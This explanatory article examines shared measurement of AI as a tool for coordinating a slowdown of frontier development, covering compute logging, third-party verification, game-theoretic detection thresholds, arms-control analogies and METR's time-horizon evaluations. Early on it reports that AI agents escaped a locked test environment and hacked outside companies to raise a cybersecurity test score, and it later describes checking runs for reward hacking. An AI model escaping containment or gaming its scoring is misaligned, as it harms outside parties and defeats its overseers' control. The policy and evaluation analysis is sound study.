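# Shared measurement of AI as a way to coordinate developers and expose misuse

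## What shared measurement of AI is for

Shared measurement of AI means producing facts about AI systems, and about how companies build and use them, that several parties can all rely on. The tests, logs, instruments, institutions and access rights that produce such facts make up a measurement infrastructure. Researchers proposed one in 2021 to help governments keep up with a fast-moving industry. By 2026 many people in that industry also saw it as a way to help rival developers, and rival states, slow down together.

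In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society might need a way to gain time. But each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one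 for tools to use if slowing ever became necessary.

This kind of slowing is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, usually with several developers acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

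Shared measurement matters because a promise to slow down does little to reassure rivals who cannot check whether it is being kept. The case for it rests on two separate claims. The coordination claim is that shared facts let willing parties act jointly. The detection claim is that detailed measurement makes violations and misuse harder to conceal. The coordination claim could hold even if the detection claim fails, because two companies that both want to slow down might be able to coordinate using published figures that a determined cheat could fake.

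### How developers make and use a model

A developer first pretrains a neural network on vast amounts of text and code, adjusting the network's parameters, or weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The pretraining loss is the average prediction error on text held out from training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure this later learning.

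The next stage is deployment, when the company runs the finished model for customers, through an app or a programming interface, and for its own staff, sometimes before any customer has seen it. Internal use has become important. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. A model the public knows nothing about can therefore speed up work on its successor, and tests of released products will miss this.

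All these stages run on specialised chips in data centres. Compute, the amount of computing work they take, is measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip use. Developers can use largely the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so an outsider who counts a developer's chips learns what they could be used for but little about how they are being used.

Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it. The developer cannot see what people do with the copies and cannot recall them.

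### Evaluation, monitoring and verification

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Anthropic repeats one such test with each new model, giving the model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single result.

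Monitoring is the ongoing observation of an activity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing workloads, including the chip-hours used and the account or person responsible, and publish a summary perhaps every two weeks. Unlike an evaluation, which gives a reading at one moment, such a log could show a company moving its chips from serving customers to building the next model.

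Verification is checking whether a declaration is true. In the same proposal, a third-party auditor examines the published summary. Without the auditor, readers would get regular numbers but would have to trust the company that they were accurate.

### What the two claims need

Both claims depend on an accurate measure, truthful access to what is measured, coverage of the actors who matter, and a consequence once the results are known. Each of these can fail separately, as the following example shows. Suppose four developers, each with a million identical chips, agree to use at most 20% of their compute for capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. Each may then use up to 200,000 chips for this work. The chip numbers are invented, but the 20% comes from a sample disclosure by Dean and Larsen, whose matching example without pacing has 66%.

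- Accuracy: if the method misfiles 5% of all compute, a developer can use 250,000 chips for capabilities research and report 200,000 in good faith.
- Access: if a developer leaves 100,000 further chips out of its declared inventory, better classification of the declared ones will not reveal them.
- Coverage: if a fifth developer of the same size stays outside and carries on at 66%, it has 660,000 chips on capabilities research, more than any three of the participants together.
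- Consequence: if everyone can see all this and nobody has agreed what should follow, the measurement has worked and the agreement has not.

AI capabilities are already getting hard to measure accurately. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Tests near the top of their range are a poor basis for setting limits. Limits also need sound definitions, which can fail even when the measurements are accurate. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that the definition must still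 work when companies adjust or reframe their work to fall outside it.

The facts that would best reassure a rival developer may also help it catch up, so a developer that gives evaluators access has a reason to keep those facts from being published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than silence, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down still gets METR's judgement without most of the evidence behind it.

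The coverage needed depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. On his view, China would catch up before a purely American scheme had slowed development for long enough, however good its measurements were. Someone who thinks a year or two of extra safety work would achieve a great deal can accept narrower coverage, at least at first. Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because it is about AI safety research and China.

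The only consequence needed to coordinate developers may be that if one speeds up, the others stop holding back. For misuse detection, somebody needs the authority to act on what is found. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord Donald Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Even a sincere leader has a stake in which activities count towards the limit.

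### Three kinds of actor

Some actors will be careful whatever their rivals do. Measurement can help them judge when caution is due, and it lets them prove to others that they are being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for anyone else to do so. He called this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable.

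Letting evaluators in is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, though, and a well-known promise that could have required giving up a lead did not last. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

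That is the reasoning of an actor who cooperates if others do, and measurement could help such actors most. A few months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. If the statement is sincere, providing the missing verification would change what the company does. Conditional cooperators also need to know that the others are conditional cooperators too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination mechanisms might be needed. In a small exchange of this kind, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. But publishing past results does not commit anyone to future action, and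 good data can also end cooperation by showing that a rival never slowed down.

Shared facts will not persuade actors who mean to evade detection, such as a state with a secret data centre, a company that hides a training run, or a customer who wants a model's help with a cyberattack. Measurement can only make hiding harder and more likely to fail, and that requires instruments and records the evader does not control. Anthropic considers detection a lower bar than verification, but still much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Misuse by customers is easier to observe when they use the developer's own service, but the developer cannot observe them this way when they run an open-weight model themselves.

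Real organisations will not fit neatly into these types. Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify capabilities research, or shift work onto outside compute, without anyone intending to deceive. Staff under pressure to meet a target may classify each doubtful case in whichever way helps them meet it. A scheme designed only for honest conditional cooperators would therefore miss a good deal of this, even if every participant fit that description.

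### Where the idea came from

The proposal behind much of this predates the worry about automated AI research. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Their examples were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise people. They observed that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but relied on convening experts for AI, which was slow and ad hoc. The field was already producing benchmarks and open research papers, but somebody in government had to collect and use them.

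Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so continually. They took audits of facial recognition as their model. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and IBM updated its product in response. The US standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred systems. Both were periodic checks, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results. They proposed that governments set the objectives and keep the core datasets, partly to build expertise among public staff and partly so that industry would not be evaluating itself.

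They advised starting small, with pilot projects tied to a definite policy need, because a measurement body could easily end up producing information that no decision-maker used. The pilots they suggested included:

- surveying AI datasets to see whom they represent, and funding new ones to fill the gaps;
- analysing research publications to see where a country is strong or falling behind;
- holding competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems, or to test industrial robots;
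- tracking the use of AI for particular economic tasks, and concrete cases of harm;
- monitoring who controls the talent, data and compute that AI progress depends on.

The last of these comes closest to what pacing would require. The others show how much the purpose of measurement has changed. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to examine what any customer could buy, and expressly did not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. They also hoped that better measures would speed up commercially useful research and help countries compare their strengths. A government that learns from such comparisons that it is falling behind could just as easily decide to race.

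Progress at the time was slow. VentureBeat's coverage of the proposal noted public registers of algorithms in Amsterdam and Helsinki, while a US bill that would have required companies to study and fix flawed systems had stalled. Several governments have since set up institutes that test models. According to GovAI, companies' own safety policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Information from inside the developers is newer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November and proposes writing such access into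 law.

The science of AI measurement is less settled than these institutions might suggest. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods for evaluating AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, still lack agreed standards of scientific validity. Much of the new information also comes from the companies it describes. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build the measurement infrastructure, private firms would fund measurement schemes to suit their own commercial interests. Clark co-founded Anthropic and was already working there when he co-wrote that warning.

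## Deciding what rivals need to know about each other

The builders of a measurement infrastructure must decide early which facts it will produce and who will see them. Showing everything to everyone is a bad idea. A developer has a reason to keep its promise if it learns that a rival is keeping one, but it may have a reason to speed up if it learns that it is two months behind. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out fairly exactly when each kind of news helps, though they usually invent the payoffs in their models.

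### How much detection a promise needs

Suppose two developers promise each other to hold back, and each decides every quarter whether to keep the promise or race. A developer gets c in a quarter when both hold back, and t when it secretly races while the other holds back. Once cooperation has broken down and both race, each gets p. The largest of these payoffs is t and the smallest is p. (A developer that holds back while its rival races gets even less than p, but the calculation doesn't need that payoff.) This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single quarter, racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, so holding back is worthwhile only if it leads to higher payoffs in later quarters.

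The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. If a developer cheats in a given quarter, the other detects it with probability q. After a detection, both race permanently.

A developer that keeps its promise gets c every quarter, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). If it cheats for one quarter, it gains t − c straight away. But with probability q it then loses c − p in every later quarter, and that stream of losses is worth δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when the gain is no larger than q times the loss, which rearranges to:

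q ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c) / (δ(c − p))

A developer that plans to cheat every quarter faces the same comparison each time, so the condition covers that case too.

Suppose t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1. A rival then gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a quarter if cooperation breaks down, so the needed q is (1 − δ)/δ. That is about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.67 at δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.5 detection has to be certain, and below that no monitoring of this kind is enough. When rivals are patient, as at δ = 0.9, a check that misses eight cheats out of nine can still hold an agreement together, because a rival that is caught loses all the future benefits of cooperation.

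A scheme's q is usually lower than the detection rate of its best instrument, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheat will choose whichever way round the monitoring is least likely to get it caught. So a scheme that catches 90% of violations in declared data centres and 10% in undeclared ones has a q of roughly 0.1, which is slightly too low even in the patient case.

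*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. It finds that a longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The formula shows the same effect. If the two developers above learn results once a year instead of once a quarter, a quarterly δ of 0.9 becomes a yearly δ of about 0.66, and each check must catch a cheat 52% of the time.

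Monitoring also raises alarms about honest developers. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an alarm in any quarter when both keep their promises, and that any alarm ends cooperation for good, since nobody can tell a false one from a true one. An honest agreement then lasts 20 quarters on average. At δ = 0.9 its value to each side falls from 30 to about 23.8, where racing from the start is worth 10. Cooperation is now worth less, and holding back no longer guarantees it. With a false-alarm rate f, the condition becomes:

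q ≥ f + (1 − δ + δf)(t − c) / (δ(c − p))

Here q includes every alarm that follows cheating, whatever triggered it. A 5% false-alarm rate raises the needed q from about 0.11 to about 0.21. Less patient rivals can tolerate much less error. At δ = 0.6, a false-alarm rate above about 17% makes cooperation impossible even if monitoring catches all cheating.

Rivals can reduce false alarms by confirming an alarm before acting on it. Say two independent checks each catch a cheat 60% of the time and each have the 5% false-alarm rate. Acting only when both raise an alarm cuts detection to 36%, which is still plenty to deter cheating at δ = 0.9, and false alarms to 0.25%, so an honest agreement lasts 400 quarters on average. But confirmation takes time, and the honest side may not have much of it.

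### When a lead is decisive

The detection condition assumes that the honest side can still respond usefully once it detects cheating. That may fail in AI, for example if the cheater's models take over its research and nobody can catch up afterwards. A punishment that may never arrive is a weak deterrent, and a lower δ represents this. If patience alone would give δ = 0.9, but each quarter has a one-in-three chance of being the contest's last, the effective δ is 0.6.

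That version assumes the contest is equally likely to end whether or not anyone cheats, but more realistically, cheating would bring the end about. If δ stays at 0.9 and each quarter of cheating has a 20% chance of producing a permanent lead worth 5 a quarter, the q needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to about 0.39. If the chance of a permanent lead is above 44%, cheating is the better choice even when detection is certain. Better instruments cannot help at that point, so the parties would have to find out about cheating sooner, be able to restart faster, or make a lead worth less.

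Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes such a case for a pause between a leading country and a follower. The follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it catches up. The leader therefore has a twelve-month window to respond. Gan assigns a payoff of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a successful breakout and 1.0 to an open race, so compared with cooperating, a follower that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A 32% chance of detection within the window is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but it doesn't prevent cheating, since a follower that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

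The window also shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months while both sides' capabilities stay frozen, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, although the visible gap stays the same. Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating sooner, which costs increasingly more, and after 18.9 months the two countries would no longer be willing to pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

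Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates should not be taken seriously. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first. But the window shrinks in every variant Gan tries that has one, and near-equals have the least time. If passing the rival is decisive, an equal that advances in secret wins at once, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it. A monitoring scheme designed around the gap between two public models could therefore look adequate for years after it had stopped being adequate.

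### When rivals mainly need reassurance

In the cases so far, a developer did better by cheating on a cooperative rival than by cooperating. If t is smaller than c, it does worse by cheating, and the formula requires no detection. This is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. It is stable for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares.

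Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has this structure. They reason that a system powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if that state lost control of it. Racing to build it could provoke rivals to attack, and winning could put so much power in a few hands that it destroyed the political system the winner meant to defend. If so, a state that expected its rival to hold back would want to hold back too.

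Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability r, then holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). Holding back is better once r is above one in nine, and even very poor verification can provide that much confidence. But the threshold is low largely because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

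Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would race. It thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of its rival building it, an outcome the state considers just as bad. Measurement could change this decision without making the state more cautious. If credible evidence of the rival's restraint lowered the state's estimate of the second risk below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice.

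In an assurance game, how the two sides receive the evidence also matters. An intelligence agency that secretly confirms a rival's restraint reassures only its own government. The rival may still worry that this government will race out of fear, and may race first. Common knowledge, in which each side knows that the other prefers restraint, knows that the other knows the same about it, and so on, removes this worry. A report that both sides receive together, or a statement that both sign in public, can create common knowledge. Creating it was part of John Schulman's reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

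A designer who does not know whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt should probably plan for the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and that the threat of retaliation in repeated play can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. The detection condition above describes when that threat is strong enough. However, planning for a prisoner's dilemma requires more intrusive monitoring than a stag hunt would need.

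Measurement can also help decide which game rivals are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states regard catastrophe as much worse than losing the race, each pauses whatever the other does, but if they fear it less than losing, both race. Between these extremes, there are conditions under which each will pause if it trusts the other to, and others under which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Near-parity favours racing, while uncertainty about whether anyone can win makes a pause possible in more cases.

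So good evidence that racing is dangerous can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and good evidence that the race is close can do the reverse. In this model, evidence about risk can also encourage racing, for example if it convincingly shows that the next generation of AI systems is easy to control.

### When knowing more makes the race worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that information about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster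 that is equally bad for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting illustrative values into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

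| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can be careful. The winner is then unlikely to be reckless, because that happens only when both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Its safety level can be at most the lead divided by e, because with any more the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Two strong teams with similar capabilities will therefore both take large risks, and if μ is large, two teams are more often close in capability than both weak. The exception, shown in the last row of the table, is that publishing capabilities makes the race safer when enmity and μ are both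 low.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. Public information then leads rivals to compete less if they find that they are far apart, but to cut corners if they find that they are close.

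Which effect is larger depends mostly on decisiveness, m. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. Rivals who do not know their own capability are always at least as safe as rivals who know only their own, but developers that constantly test their models cannot choose that ignorance. If automated AI research lets a small lead grow quickly, the coming years fall in the range where public knowledge is more dangerous, but nobody has a way of measuring m.

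Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Credible disclosure of the Soviet position might have prevented much of this buildup. Disclosure had the opposite effect in 1957, when the United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik that it was narrowly behind and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Both examples are hand-picked, and the missile case involved a bluff as well as a secret, so they are evidence that both effects can happen but little evidence of how often.

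Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. The preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. They also tended to make more unsafe choices when they were behind, though this pattern was statistically weaker. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken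 the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

This is all consistent with the detection condition. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement with each other, and they learn about ability, whereas detection is about conduct. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their behaviour depend on what others do. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. The practical difficulty is that one measurement often reveals both conduct and ability.

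### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this difficulty explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their account, fear of cheating should not be enough to prevent a deal, because any state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war.

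In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to drop the deal and exploit what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one. Suppose two AI developers need the 21% detection rate calculated above, but any inspection that catches more than 15% of violations would also expose training methods valuable enough for the rival to break the agreement and use them. The developers will not agree, even if both want to slow down.

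Iraq is their starkest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. The sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of the palaces and the office. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but by then it had none.

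Some agreements can be verified without revealing too much to a rival. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open view, but could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Britain, for one, feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty worked with much more limited inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

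Coe and Vaynman find that when transparency and security don't conflict, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is and however slowly the other side responds. This seems to conflict with Gan's result that no finite monitoring deters an equally matched rival, but the two results assume different timing. With perfect monitoring, the honest side learns of cheating immediately and is no worse off than if there had been no deal. Gan's monitoring always takes some time, and the honest side makes no progress while it waits. A developer that has really paused its research is in the same position as the honest side in Gan's model.

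The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspection has to be more intrusive when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that it reveals more when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI has both problems. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because today it would take enormous data centres that are hard to hide and that a state could keep separate from its military computing. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train across many sites or with much less compute. Commercial developers are already a harder case, since they serve customers and train new models on largely the same chips.

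For developers, the danger is mostly that disclosure helps competitors. In Gan's model, the follower closes about 11% of the capability gap each month by picking up the leader's methods, which accounts for 81% of its progress at the start. Halving that flow lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. An inspection scheme that leaked methods would shorten the catch-up time, leaving the leader less time to respond to what the inspectors find.

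Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see everything but reveal only whether a party had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report any cheating it found and believe that the other side had not infiltrated it. That was not the case in Iraq. METR's assessment of Anthropic, with published conclusions and redacted evidence, is an early attempt at this kind of monitoring in AI. Researchers are also working on inspection methods that can answer a question without exposing the underlying data.

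### Sorting the facts

These results suggest testing any proposed disclosure by asking what a rival would do differently after learning it. A fact is about compliance if it helps the rival decide whether to keep cooperating, about risk if it changes the rival's view of how dangerous the technology is, and about competitive position if it helps the rival work out how close the race is or which method to copy. Each recipient should then get the least detailed version that still lets it make the relevant decision.

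| Kind of fact | Example, under the 20% limit on capabilities research | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The developer stayed within 20% this quarter, and the check would have caught a breach of a stated size with a stated probability | Every party, at the same time, and well inside the response window |
| Risk | A new model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, or a safeguard failed in testing | Every party, governments and the public, without details that would help someone repeat the attack |
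| Competitive position | The number of chips, the training methods, the date the next model will be ready | An evaluator that all parties trust, under a duty of confidence |

Many measurements belong in more than one row and have to be split. To confirm that a developer used 20% of its chips, an auditor must know how many chips it has, but a rival needs only the auditor's answer. A test of whether a model can automate AI research is harder to split, because the finding that makes everyone take the risk seriously also shows who is ahead. The evaluator could report that at least one developer has passed a danger level without saying which, although with only three or four developers, the others may guess which one.

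Information about who is ahead, and by how much, should sometimes be released more widely. The missile race suggests correcting a rival that wrongly believes it is far behind, and a developer that really is far behind may stop taking risks once it knows. But a developer cannot safely disclose the gap only when it is wide, because others would then infer from its silence that the race is close. The parties therefore need to decide whether to publish positions at all before any of them knows the figures.

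## Testing what models can do

Most shared facts about risk come from capability evaluations. An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, counts its successes and compares the results with what people can do. The counting is much easier than choosing the tasks, getting the model to perform as well as it can, and working out what a failure means.

### From a worry to a score

An evaluator starts with an ability a model might develop, such as taking over AI research or attacking computer networks, and looks for smaller tasks that anyone with that ability could complete. METR uses tasks from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. In AXRP's *47* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, METR researcher David Rein said it does so because the dangers it worries about most depend on these skills, and because a program can check the answers, which is very hard to do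 for a short story. He agreed with the criticism that the results overstate what models can do in other fields, because developers concentrate on the same fields METR tests.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's original 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from only a few example files. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

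METR then timed people on these tasks. For the longer ones, it used professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked with the same tools as the models and earned bonuses for success and speed. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR leaves out the rest. For 21 tasks it had no usable time, so researchers estimated one.

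METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current routine for testing a model. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, receive the results and continue over many steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each real task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. The runs should take about a day, but equipment and tasks break, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

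METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task is graded on a scale, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves, so a model that gets most of the way there still fails. Programs and human reviewers also check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

### The time horizon

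A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

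p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. A computer finds the h and β that best match the model's results.

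Suppose a model makes nine attempts at each of four lengths of task, with these invented results:

| Human time for the task | Successes out of 9 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 11% |

The best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 1, using natural logarithms. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% time horizon of 73 seconds. A developer that wants to hand over work without checking it should use these shorter horizons. Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying should use the 50% horizon of 2 hours, or the horizon at an even lower success rate.

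GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% success rate at that length comes partly from the model's unreliability and partly from differences between tasks that take people equally long.

The longest tasks strongly affect the result. If the model in the table had succeeded in three of the 16-hour attempts instead of one, its 50% horizon would rise from 2 hours to about 3. Its 80% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to about 23, even though the model had done better, because the fitted curve would be flatter. To estimate the uncertainty, METR randomly resamples its tasks and the model's attempts at them thousands of times, refitting the curve each time.

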